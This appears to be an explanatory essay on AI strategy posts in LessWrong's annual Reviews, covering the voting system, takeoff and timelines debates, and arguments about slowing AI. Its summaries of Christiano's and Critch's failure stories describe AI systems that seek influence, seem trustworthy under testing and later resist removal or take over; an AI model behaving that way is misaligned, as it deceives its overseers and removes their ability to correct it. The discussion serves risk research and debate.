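# AI strategy and governance essays in the LessWrong annual Reviews, 2018 to 2024

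## How the Review works and what a place in it means

LessWrong is an internet forum for long posts about reasoning, artificial intelligence and many other subjects. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it to promote rationality and draw attention to the dangers of advanced AI. Since 2019 its members have run a yearly Review. Each winter they nominate posts from the year before, criticise them in writing, and vote on which have lasting value. Each Review is named after the year its posts appeared, so the 2018 Review ran from November 2019 to January 2020, and the 2024 Review closed in February 2026.

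Many of the posts concern AI strategy: how fast AI will advance once it nears human ability ("takeoff"), when that will happen ("timelines"), whether to slow the work down, and how AI companies and governments should behave. The seven Reviews record which of these posts the forum's members still valued a year or more later. The members are a small group with a strong prior interest in AI risk, and even the busiest Review drew only about 400 voters.

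### Why the forum looks back

Posts on LessWrong collect karma, a running score from readers' up and down votes. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, wrote in *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020) that the Review waits a year before judging posts because such votes are "ephemeral and frequently news-driven". His colleague Ben Pace listed three aims when he announced the first results in *2018 Review* (2020). The first was to give authors better feedback and rewards. The second was to create common knowledge of what the community thought, so that members knew the general opinion and knew that others knew it too. The third was to help the team use the votes to compile a "best of" collection, at first as printed books.

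LessWrong compares the process to peer review. In *The 2024 LessWrong Review* (2025), the organiser who writes as RobertM, a self-described sceptic of the exercise, argues that few of the forum's questions can be settled by a quick experiment, so someone has to go back and check whether the posts that excited readers still make sense.

### Three phases

The current procedure takes about two months. Raymond Arnold's *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024) describes it in detail, and the 2024 Review kept the same rules.

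Members cast preliminary votes for two weeks. Anyone whose account predates the year under Review may take part, and a post needs positive votes from two people to advance. Four weeks of written reviews follow. Arnold asked for information that voters could use. By that standard, "I link people to this post a lot" is more helpful than "this post is great", and a report of how the post changed someone's plans is better still. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, which lasts another two weeks. The ballot page makes voters skim the reviews before they settle on a vote. Moderators rely heavily on the result to choose the winners but keep some editorial discretion.

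The first Review was simpler. Members wrote 207 nominations, and two nominations were enough to put a post forward. 75 posts went to the vote, most of them with a review. The organisers later added preliminary voting because the forum kept growing, from 1,703 posts in 2018 to 5,330 in 2022.

### What a vote costs

Each voter has 500 points to divide among positive and negative votes. The first unit of a vote's strength uses one point, and each further unit uses one more than the last, so a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. Strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9 uses 45. The full 500 points are enough for eleven votes of strength 9 or fifty of strength 4. In *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019), Pace explained that this rising scale makes voters work out what a little more support for one post is worth to them compared with a little more for another.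 The totals therefore reflect how strongly voters feel about a post as well as how many liked it.

In 2018, one voter gave "Realism about Rationality" a vote of −30, almost the strongest possible. This used 30 × 31 / 2 = 465 of the voter's 500 points and left 35 for the other 74 posts. The same 465 points would have covered ten votes of strength 9. A commenter suspected an accident. The 2018 ballot also let people pick labels such as "No", which the software converted into points, and if someone had labelled only one post, the software might have put the whole budget into it. The organisers replied that they had capped the conversion to prevent this. A lone "No" could use at most 24 points and come out at about −6, so the −30 was deliberate.

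Members can also influence the results by casting many small votes. Somebody who wanted AI posts as a class to do badly could use 500 points to give −1 to 250 of them and +1 to 250 other posts, which would add a two-point gap in score between each of those AI posts and each of the others. At least one member raised this worry with the organisers, who said they would probably keep presenting the winning AI posts separately from the other winners.

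### Who votes, and whose votes count for more

Pace counted 59 ballots in 2018, from 430 eligible members. Arnold and Habryka's *2019 Review* (2021) reported 88. The number of ballots passed 200 in Arnold's *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), rose slightly in his *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023), and rose sharply again in Pace's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024). It peaked in Arnold's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025).

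| Review | Posts nominated | Posts in the final vote | Voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 75 | 75 | 59 |
| 2019 | 121 | 116 | 88 |
| 2020 | 400 | 121 | 211 |
| 2021 | 452 | 149 | 238 |
| 2022 | 579 | 168 | 333 |
| 2023 | 662 | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

The columns are not perfectly consistent. For 2018 and 2019 the nomination counts cover only posts that cleared that stage; the 2019 figure comes from *Thread for making 2019 Review accountability commitments* (2020). For 2023 and 2024 the organisers counted only reviewed posts that finished with a positive total. (The published 2023 ranking actually lists 214 posts.)

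The number of voters also overstates how many people shaped the ranking. In 2023 the organisers asked everyone to cast at least six votes, and 161 of the 408 voters did. In 2024, 135 of 363 cast that many. Most voters in both years therefore voted on five posts or fewer. In 2022 the 121 voters with 1,000 or more karma, a little over a third of all voters, cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes.

Established members have always had extra influence, though the method has changed. In the 2018 Review, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. The 2019 Review opened voting to everyone who had registered before 2019, but the moderators chose essays for the book mainly from the 1,000-karma group's tally. The two groups' results barely differed in that Review. In the 2020 Review, the established users ranked a draft report on AI timelines first, while the full electorate preferred microCOVID.org, a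 Covid risk calculator, by a landslide. Arnold displayed the established users' ranking for 2020. For 2021, he awarded prizes mainly on a combined score that counted established users' votes three times as much as anyone else's, as he explained in *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023).

Arnold disliked the sudden jump at 1,000 karma, and in 2023 he replaced it with a sliding scale. The system now multiplies each review vote by the voter's "Strong Vote power", the number of points their strong upvote adds to an ordinary post. Active users soon reach a multiplier of about 6. Most long-term members have 8 or 9, a few have 14, and each further step takes roughly twice as much karma as the last. The 2024 Review used the same system. To protect anonymity, the results pages show votes before multiplication, so outsiders cannot calculate the final scores from them.

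### How far to trust a place

The published rankings for 2020 to 2023 start at 0, so a post listed at 3 came fourth. It is doubtful that it really beat the post in fifth place. In 2018 the typical post received 17 votes, and Pace estimated that changing its score by 10 to 15 would move it about ten places. Two or three voters with moderate opinions could change a score by that much. The voter who spent 465 points on one post could have moved it twenty places or more.

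The first count also had mistakes. For half of the voting period, the ballot listed posts in order of nominations instead of shuffling them, and the top fifteen or so drew 15 to 30 per cent more voters than the rest. An error in the formula for how many points each vote used gave everyone one free unit on each negative vote. The team corrected for this on the 18 ballots that had gone over budget, which shifted a few posts by one to three positions. It also threw out a ballot that had used 10,000 points. Pace judged the result good "to about 10 places", and thought it very unlikely that the posts at the very top belonged much lower.

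That estimate covers only 2018. The average number of votes per post rose from 17 to about 30 by 2022, which should make the scores somewhat more stable, but the list was also more than twice as long. It seems safest to treat a gap of under ten places as a tie in any year, except perhaps among the top-ranked posts.

### What voters are judging

A vote in the Review rates an essay's importance. On Arnold's scale, a 1 means "it was good", a 4 "it was quite important" and a 9 "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". A member who thinks an essay is mistaken can still give it a 9 for starting the right argument. Reviewers are asked about accuracy, but voters decide how much the answers matter. Voters also don't have to read everything on the ballot. In *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* (2020), a member daunted by 75 posts learned that the default vote was neutral and that skipping posts was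 fine.

In February 2024 the site gave the Review's winners a permanent page called "The LeastWrong", which the moderator kave announced in *New LessWrong review winner UI (“The LeastWrong” section and full-art post pages)*, and members argued about what a place in the Review means. One commenter objected that the name suggested posts that had proved accurate, when voters also rewarded originality, depth and claims that were "big if true". Another pointed out that people vote for a post because it mattered to them personally or because they cite it often, and that the official guidance on what a vote means had changed over the years. The team renamed the page "Best of LessWrong". A high place for an essay that makes a forecast does not mean that voters found the forecast had come true.

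Absence from the ranking is even harder to interpret. In 2022, 363 posts had enough preliminary votes to go forward, but 195 of them dropped out because nobody reviewed them. Some had presumably been forgotten, while others may have had admirers who were too busy that month to write a review. A commenter on the 2024 launch post pointed out that if a post has no reviews, a negative one puts it on the ballot. Someone who thinks the post doesn't deserve a place therefore does better to say nothing, or to wait until an admirer has reviewed it.

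### Rising and falling

Each post goes through only one Review, so its place never changes. Members cannot put a 2018 essay back on the ballot, even if later events have made it look wise or foolish. An essay can still gain or lose standing in three other ways.

A post's rank can change between the preliminary and the final vote. The preliminary totals are public while reviewers are writing, and Arnold encourages anyone who thinks a post is ranked too low to write a review saying so. In *The 2021 Review Phase* (2023) he asked especially for thorough reviews of the top-scoring posts, so the early leaders tend to get the closest reading. A large change in rank suggests that the reviews changed minds, though different people may have voted in the two rounds. This change can't be measured for 2018, which had nominations instead of a preliminary vote.

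A post can also place much higher or lower in the Review than its karma would predict. After the first Review, a reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and vote score, or 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down heavily because of its author. The first figure means that karma accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in scores. The link looked weakest among posts with more than about 150 karma, possibly because very visible posts attract upvotes just by being visible. Habryka saw a similarly weak link in 2019 and was reassured, because a Review that merely reproduced the karma ranking would have been wasted effort. A commenter on the 2024 launch post suggested subtracting one ranking from the other to find the posts that were "popular but not endorsed".

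The written reviews can also change opinion of an essay, whatever its place. Reviewers sometimes praise a post's influence while rejecting its main claim, and some authors use self-reviews to withdraw part of what they wrote. These judgements used to get lost in old comment threads. Since the 2023 Review, the site has displayed any review with 10 or more karma next to the winning post, including critical ones.

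A kind of essay can also rise or fall, if posts of that kind place better in one year's Review than in another's. This comparison bears most directly on changing views, but it is the least controlled, because the voters, the vote weights and the supply of essays all changed between Reviews.

### How "AI Strategy" became a category

Comparing kinds of essay requires sorting them, but the site had no heading for strategy in the first five Reviews. Pace's 2018 results listed the AI posts separately, 20 of the 75, but that list included both arguments about takeoff and mathematical work on the nature of agents.

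The winners' page of February 2024 divided the top 50 posts of each Review into six "books": Rationality, Optimization, World, Practical, AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety. An earlier list in the site's code, *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, used different categories, with the takeoff essays and the technical ones together under "ai". Its "optimization" category includes "Let's think about slowing down AI"; "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", which also argues for hindering AI development; and the "Death With Dignity" post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The same category includes a primer on voting theory and a series on land taxes. An essay on "safetywashing", the use of safety talk as public relations, is under "misc".

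That arrangement has some logic, since slowing down AI is largely a problem of getting people to coordinate, as voting and taxation are. But it scattered the strategy essays across three categories. The organisers grouped them under "AI Strategy" in 2024, after voting in the first five Reviews had ended, so members had not voted on them under that heading, and any count of strategy winners from those years depends on how the organisers sorted the posts.

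## The 2018 to 2020 Reviews, on takeoff speed, failure scenarios and timelines

The first ballot, for 2018, had few strategy essays. Its 20 AI posts included at least two: "Arguments about fast takeoff" by Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and "Will AI See Sudden Progress?" by Katja Grace. Christiano's essay came 4th of all 75 posts in the *2018 Review*, and Grace's finished outside the top 15. The other AI posts near the top were mostly about the theory of agents or technical research agendas.

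### Gradual takeoff

Many people who worried about AI at the time expected a "fast takeoff", in which one project's system goes from modest ability to overwhelming power before the rest of the world can react. Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The name misled some readers, because the change would still be fast. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and Christiano thought the dangerous part of the process might last only a few years. One commenter pointed out that the definition should require the four-year period to end before the one-year period begins, because any four years that include a one-year doubling will themselves show a doubling unless the economy shrinks in the other three.

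Christiano's main argument is that a crude version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. If a crude general AI would have almost as much impact as a good one, the world will already have changed enormously by the time the good one arrives. He thought history mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans are vastly better at science and technology. If AI has to cross a similar gap, a modest increase in computing power could turn a nearly useless system into a dominant one. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, so their lack of it is weak evidence of what happens when somebody is trying to produce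 it, as AI developers will be when they try to make their systems useful at every stage. He similarly argued that a cruder AI will be improving itself slowly before any AI can improve itself quickly.

A commenter who set out MIRI's position thought the real disagreement was about whether anything nearly as useful as general AI would exist before general AI did. The answer matters for planning, because Christiano pictured governments and companies making decisions in a world that weaker AI had already upended, while believers in fast takeoff pictured a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. Christiano did not think gradual takeoff was safer, and he agreed with a commenter that it would force well-behaved AIs to compete with badly behaved ones already in use.

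Several readers wrote that the essay had moved them towards gradual takeoff. One who already knew Christiano's view moved away from it, because he had expected a careful statement of it to be more convincing. Christiano answered that people who know his views should react that way about half the time. Voters ranked the essay 4th, although its reviewer advised against putting it in the "best of" collection. The reviewer called it sound, mainly because Christiano was fair to his opponents, but wrote that it began in the middle of a conversation and that newcomers would struggle to follow it.

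Grace's *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* (2018) appeared at almost the same time and introduced a collection of arguments for a sudden jump. She found none of them very compelling, but so many thoughtful people expected a jump that she suspected she was missing something. The collection, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), came from the research project where she worked. AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, a 2007 jump in computer chess equaled a little over five years of progress. The project knew of no convincing reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare. By April 2020, AI Impacts had extended its search for historical jumps to 37 technological trends.

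One member nominated Grace's essay because it and Christiano's were "all one conversation". Voters with limited points may have seen little reason to support both.

Proponents of fast takeoff took a long time to answer. Gloor asked in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019) why nobody had written a substantial reply after fourteen months, and said that the longer the silence lasted, the less weight he gave to fast takeoff. Yudkowsky debated Christiano at length in late 2021, and the transcript came 49th in the next Review. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

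### Catastrophe without a sudden takeover

If AI advances gradually and visibly, it is less obvious how things could go catastrophically wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), which won the 2019 Review, Christiano addressed this problem with two stories about what might happen if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want.

In the first scenario, society gets very good at pursuing whatever it can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use trial and error to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Machine learning widens the gap between how well society pursues goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces reduce reported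 crime by suppressing complaints. People fix the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand or steer. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, and any country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

In the second story, training tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own sake will score well too, because doing its job well gets it more responsibility. Tests of trustworthiness favour the systems that are best at seeming trustworthy. These systems stay useful until some shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, makes recovery impossible. Then many of them fail at once, and people can't get rid of them. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He saw some hope in training being gradual, because a system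 might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to scheme.

Members valued the essay for supplying a disaster story that fitted gradual takeoff, and Zack Davis nominated it for that reason. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah also nominated it. He admitted that it gave little detail, but said the second story described the kind of future he was working to prevent. The reviewer orthonormal called it essential reading alongside MIRI's research agenda, because Christiano thought researchers could make AI safe by adapting current methods and MIRI doubted it. Another reviewer, niplav, suspected that the first story had already begun, and pointed to friends whose attention the internet had captured, though he had not researched the question.

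Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, came to think this scenario less likely after he went back to the essay for examples of influence-seeking systems and found the account too vague to use. It didn't specify which systems would fail, whether they would need control of armies or infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate. He had already asked why powerful AI systems would want a general collapse when they had the most to lose from one. He pointed out that the world's leaders could in theory all launch coups on the same day, but nobody expects them to. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied with the example of China's warlord era, when many commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo accepted that AI systems would probably reach the point where a joint failure was possible, but remained doubtful that disaster would come in this form.

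Carl Shulman complained that the wording hid the violence. A Vox journalist had read the first story as one of human irrelevance, and had taken "influence" in the second to mean persuasion. Shulman thought readers needed to know that AI systems would end up controlling the armed forces. Christiano agreed that he had described the end state badly. He had concentrated on the earlier period because he thought it would be too late to change course by the time robot armies appeared. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

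Ngo's complaint is the most damaging to the essay as a forecast, because a story this loose would fit many different histories. It is less damaging to the essay as an account of mechanisms, which is how most of its supporters seem to read it.

### Other essays of 2019, and one that nobody reviewed

In a second essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano asked how much it would help to have AI that does what its users want. He considered the idea that people with such AI could copy any strategy that hostile AI systems used to gain influence. If so, people who started with most of the world's resources could expect to keep most of the influence. He listed many ways this could fail. For instance, safety measures might make the friendly systems less capable, or people might hand their resources to an AI that only seemed trustworthy.

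One critic admired the list of exceptions but, unlike Christiano, concluded from it that the assumption was more or less false and that people should stop spending time on it. Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes, so it should lose to an AI that plans ruthlessly for the long term. Christiano replied that the relevant short-term wish is something like "gain resources and keep me in control of them", which leaves room for sophisticated planning. Wei Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes when arguing that such an AI would be safe. The essay missed the top 15, but LessWrong now lists it among the best of 2019.

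Two other essays that missed the top 15 discussed how much gradual takeoff would change. "Reframing Superintelligence", Shah's summary of a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, described advanced AI as a growing collection of specialised services instead of a single agent with its own goals. In "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even if progress was gradual, one country or company could still gain enough of a lead to dominate the rest. His essay received four reviews. Kokotajlo later decided that one of its key arguments was flawed and recommended leaving the essay out of the collection.

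"Thoughts on Human Models" asks whether the first very powerful AI systems should avoid learning to model people, since a system that understands people well can also manipulate them. When the *2019 Review* results appeared, a colleague of one of the post's authors was dismayed that it ranked so low. He considered it one of the five or so most important LessWrong posts of the previous five years for people in AI safety, but he had not said so in a review. Another member replied that voters might have learned something from such a review.

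He agreed. He said he had been short of time and had thought it uncouth to post a review that amounted to "vote for this". He had also thought his praise would carry little weight, because he was a colleague and not an alignment researcher. He now believed that even a quick comment might have prompted others to read the post and write something better. The debate he had wanted took place in the comments on the results, after voting had closed. One participant rejected most of the post's claims point by point, so a fuller debate might not have raised its place. The post's admirer said he would have minded a low place much less if members had heard the case first and found it unconvincing.

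### Cotra's forecast

The leading AI post in the next Review was a forecast, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. When posting it, Cotra asked for feedback and warned that the numbers were still in flux. Established users ranked it above the microCOVID calculator. Members of the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI safety researchers, also put it first, by a very large margin, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*.

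Cotra wanted to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. She began by asking how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used biology for a range of reference points, which she called anchors:

- At the low end, a human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second. Growing up takes about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 operations.
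- At the high end, she estimated the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10^41 operations.
- Most of her weight went to estimates in between. These assume a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, then work out how much training it would need. The answer depends heavily on whether the network can learn from feedback every few seconds or must wait much longer to find out how well it did.

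She combined the anchors into a probability distribution over the amount of computation required, then estimated how much a developer could afford each year. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. If algorithms improve tenfold in a decade, these trends together increase what a developer can buy, relative to the requirement, by a factor of about 5,000 per decade until spending reaches its ceiling. The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution below the amount of computation the developer can buy that year. This probability passed 50 per cent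 in about 2050.

In his review, Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. He likened it to climate scientists' models, and other methods to extending a line through past temperatures or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. He did not accept her date. He thought the computing requirement was probably much lower than she did, and he wanted to forecast the point after which people could no longer prevent a disaster, which might come before any economic boom. He made that case separately in "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds", where he criticised both Cotra's target and Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. But he thought people who disagreed with her should keep the model and change the inputs. Someone who expected a shortage of data to hold AI back, for example, could enter a slower rate of progress. He also thought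 it was a mistake to average her result with forecasts from cruder methods.

Yudkowsky rejected the method itself in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", published in December 2021, while members were still reviewing the posts of 2020. He pointed out that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with the brain and forecast human-level machines for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that such comparisons fail because AI does not work the way a brain does, so the computation a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI will need. A new algorithm could cut the requirement drastically, and nobody can predict the date of its discovery from a smooth trend. He suspected that a forecast of 2050 was too late.

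Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied later that month. He valued the report mainly as a rough upper limit, a reason to think that transformative AI would probably arrive this century, rather than as a precise forecast. He also noted that Yudkowsky's criticisms mostly pointed to earlier dates. This is a reasonable defence of the report, but it leaves little reason to rely on the median of 2050. Kokotajlo's point about changing the inputs also weakens the median, since the model can fit almost any view of AI progress and its answer therefore depends on the inputs the user chooses.

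The report won among established users despite the dispute, and the organisers planned to publish both replies alongside it. A year later, Yudkowsky's essay came 94th of 149 in the *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, and Karnofsky's reply did not reach the final ballot. Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", which builds on Cotra's framework, came 8th. Members evidently preferred using Cotra's model to reading arguments that it could not work. They had not simply lost interest in Yudkowsky, since his dialogue with Ngo on the difficulty of alignment came 10th.

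By then Cotra had changed her own estimate, moving her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. She had come to think that AI could be transformative without automating the whole economy, because automating AI research might be enough to make the rest follow soon afterwards. She also thought it more likely than before that systems could learn what they needed from short tasks, which take far less computation to train on.

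## The 2021 and 2022 Reviews, on short timelines, pessimism and slowing down

The 2021 Review opened on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and voting ended in January 2023. Even so, the top three posts in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* are about evidence, reputation and fair prices between friends, and the highest-ranked AI strategy essay is fifth.

### Shorter timelines

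That essay, Karnofsky's "This Can't Go On", is mainly about economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth at the present rate must therefore be a short phase in history. Karnofsky wanted to show readers who dismissed an AI-driven upheaval as too strange that their own period was already very strange.

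One reviewer objected that economic value need not use up materials, so its ceiling might be far higher than Karnofsky calculated, but still called the article great. Another cited it more than anything else Karnofsky had written in two years. A reviewer of the whole series it belongs to had once thought advanced AI was far off, and became an alignment researcher partly because of these posts.

"Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", which came 8th, grew out of Kokotajlo's disagreements with Cotra's report. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. For scale, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Kokotajlo asked what researchers could do with 2020 methods and 12 OOMs more computation, or a trillion times as much, and sketched five projects, including an enormous game-playing system and a simulation of evolution.

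Readers who think one of these projects would probably produce transformative AI should put most of their probability within those twelve factors of ten. If they give the range an 80 per cent chance of being enough and spread that probability evenly across it, each factor of ten gets nearly 7 per cent. Cotra's trends add about 3.7 factors of ten per decade, which implies roughly a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within ten years. Putting more of the probability at the lower end of the range gives earlier dates.

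The most detailed review praised Kokotajlo's question but criticised his answers. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much computation it needs, and the reviewer thought they should also ask what else people could build with that much. But Kokotajlo's examples described what went into each project and left readers to assume that the results would be amazing. One project runs 100 million trials of a program built around a giant language model. The reviewer noted that researchers could already run 10,000 trials of a smaller version on GPT-3, and that nobody had explained what the extra trials would achieve. Kokotajlo accepted that he could have argued more. He said he had been short of time and space, and uneasy about publishing designs for general AI. That unease was also why he had chosen twelve orders of magnitude instead of six.

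He also wrote the essay in ninth place, "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story that he posted in August 2021. Some of its forecasts can now be checked:

- Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Meta announced a system that played at a strong human level in November 2022.
- He expected AI assistants to become useful for serious economic work in 2026, once developers had combined language models with training in pursuing goals. This came true. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

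Voters had seen only the first of these outcomes. In his self-review, Kokotajlo wrote that he still thought the essay was great and that Diplomacy had arrived sooner than he expected. A month earlier he had felt a little bad about making chatbots so prominent in the story, but the reception of ChatGPT had since reassured him. He had become a little less worried about AI propaganda, another theme of the story, though he wasn't sure why and thought it was too early to judge that forecast.

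### How things go wrong

In "Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty", which came 10th, Yudkowsky argued that an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would have to be very good at finding plans that achieve goals, and that this ability is what makes an AI dangerous. Ngo thought AI might do much useful intellectual work before reaching that point. One reviewer of MIRI's dialogue series, which includes this one, found much of what Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares said important and obviously right, but felt the argument left little room for anyone to build on it.

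Soares was also pessimistic in his comments on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. Soares thought this much too low, and a reviewer agreed. Soares's comments came 35th in the Review.

In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", which came 20th, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies handing over more and more of their management to AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another, too quickly for people to regulate, and use up resources that people need to survive. No single AI seizes power in this scenario, and Critch argued that replacing any one company would not stop the process, because others would take over its role.

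One reviewer called Critch's essay among the most important ever written on AI catastrophe, because it showed that disaster doesn't require an agent that takes over the world. Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" ranked two places higher, and one of its reviewers valued both essays because most other disaster stories centred on one advanced project. If Critch is right, building AI that does what its owners want isn't enough to prevent disaster, because the owners are under competitive pressure too. His essay therefore makes a case for coordination even to people who are optimistic about the technical problem.

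### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the chances of survival

Voters judged the essays of 2022 in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release and after the public had begun to argue about pausing AI. The first seven posts in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* are all about AI, and the top three are part of the same argument.

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" came first. He argued that developers must make a very powerful AI safe on the first serious attempt, because failure would kill everyone, and that they have limited time to do it. He wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the big developers held back, weaker ones would catch up later unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. He concluded that whoever first built a controllable system of this kind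 would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one, but he saw no credible plan for getting that far.

In "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", which came 2nd, Yudkowsky described how people should act if humanity will probably not survive. He posted it on April Fools' Day, but the pessimism was real. He suggested that people stop counting on survival and work to improve its odds, however slightly, since that would at least make humanity's end more dignified. He also warned against wild schemes that make sense only to someone who assumes they will succeed. He thought that even if careful companies like DeepMind and Anthropic were persuaded to hold back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

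Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" came 3rd. He agreed that AI could take over and that people might fail to respond in time. But he thought weaker AI systems would speed up alignment research well before any system could easily overpower humanity, and that researchers could learn a lot from failures that didn't kill anyone. He considered the idea of a pivotal act misguided, and thought safe AI could reduce the danger in more ordinary ways, by improving research, giving governments convincing evidence of the risk, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit. The disagreement is partly the old dispute about takeoff, because Christiano's plan depends on a period in which AI is useful but not yet overwhelming.

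Reviewers of "AGI Ruin" mostly valued it for collecting the arguments in one place. One gave it a 9, and another complained only about Yudkowsky's remarks about himself. The reviewer of "Death With Dignity" suspected it was the main reason most newcomers to alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 had joined the field. Many had told him they hadn't realised how bad things looked, or had assumed MIRI had the problem under control.

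Christiano's reviewers were more interested in who was right. One wrote that where the two men disagreed, most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano. Another traced the dispute to disagreements about takeoff speed, the prospects of making current methods safe, and what kinds of argument deserve attention. Victoria Krakovna, whose survey of DeepMind's alignment team about "AGI Ruin" came 116th, listed a further crux, which was whether global cooperation is so hard that securing it would take a powerful new technology.

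The top two places don't show that voters accepted Yudkowsky's conclusions. Some of the same voters may have supported Christiano's reply, and Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", which questions whether advanced AI would be dangerous at all, came 18th. Other criticism did worse. Jeffrey Ladish's "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs", which urged people to concentrate on whatever could still lead to a win, was popular when he posted it but did not reach the final ballot. "Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records", which criticised Yudkowsky's confidence as a forecaster, came 133rd. Its reviewer agreed that almost nobody in the community had shown that their predictions were reliable, and thought the author was therefore wrong to single out Yudkowsky.

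### Grace's case for slowing down

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mainly about how to survive powerful AI once somebody builds it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asked why so few people who feared such a system were trying to delay it. She observed that they called delay hopelessly ambitious after spending fifteen years on designs for a perfectly benevolent superintelligence. She thought they should hold both projects to the same standard.

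Grace defined slowing down broadly to include reducing the general pace of AI research, moving researchers to safer kinds of work, and halting certain kinds until people could be confident they were safe. Her suggestions ranged from dramatic demonstrations of risk to restrictions on computing power. She thought many people avoided the subject because it made them think of terrorism or an impossible world government.

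She then disputed the belief that nobody can stop a valuable technology. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. Even without a treaty, countries have mostly refrained from cloning humans. Technology can also stall when nobody is resisting it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

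These examples show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence about AI because few of the technologies on her list offered a country the chance to dominate its rivals. Her case therefore depends heavily on her answer to the arms-race objection that if the United States slows down, China or a reckless company will develop advanced AI first.

Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes the other's 10 units. She then added a chance that everything is destroyed if either player builds, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table shows your average result as one of the players.

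| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

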